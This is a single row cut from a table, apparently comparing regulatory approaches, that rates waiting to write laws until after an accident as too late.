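| Waiting to write laws until after an accident | Can work if lawmakers act quickly | Too late | No |
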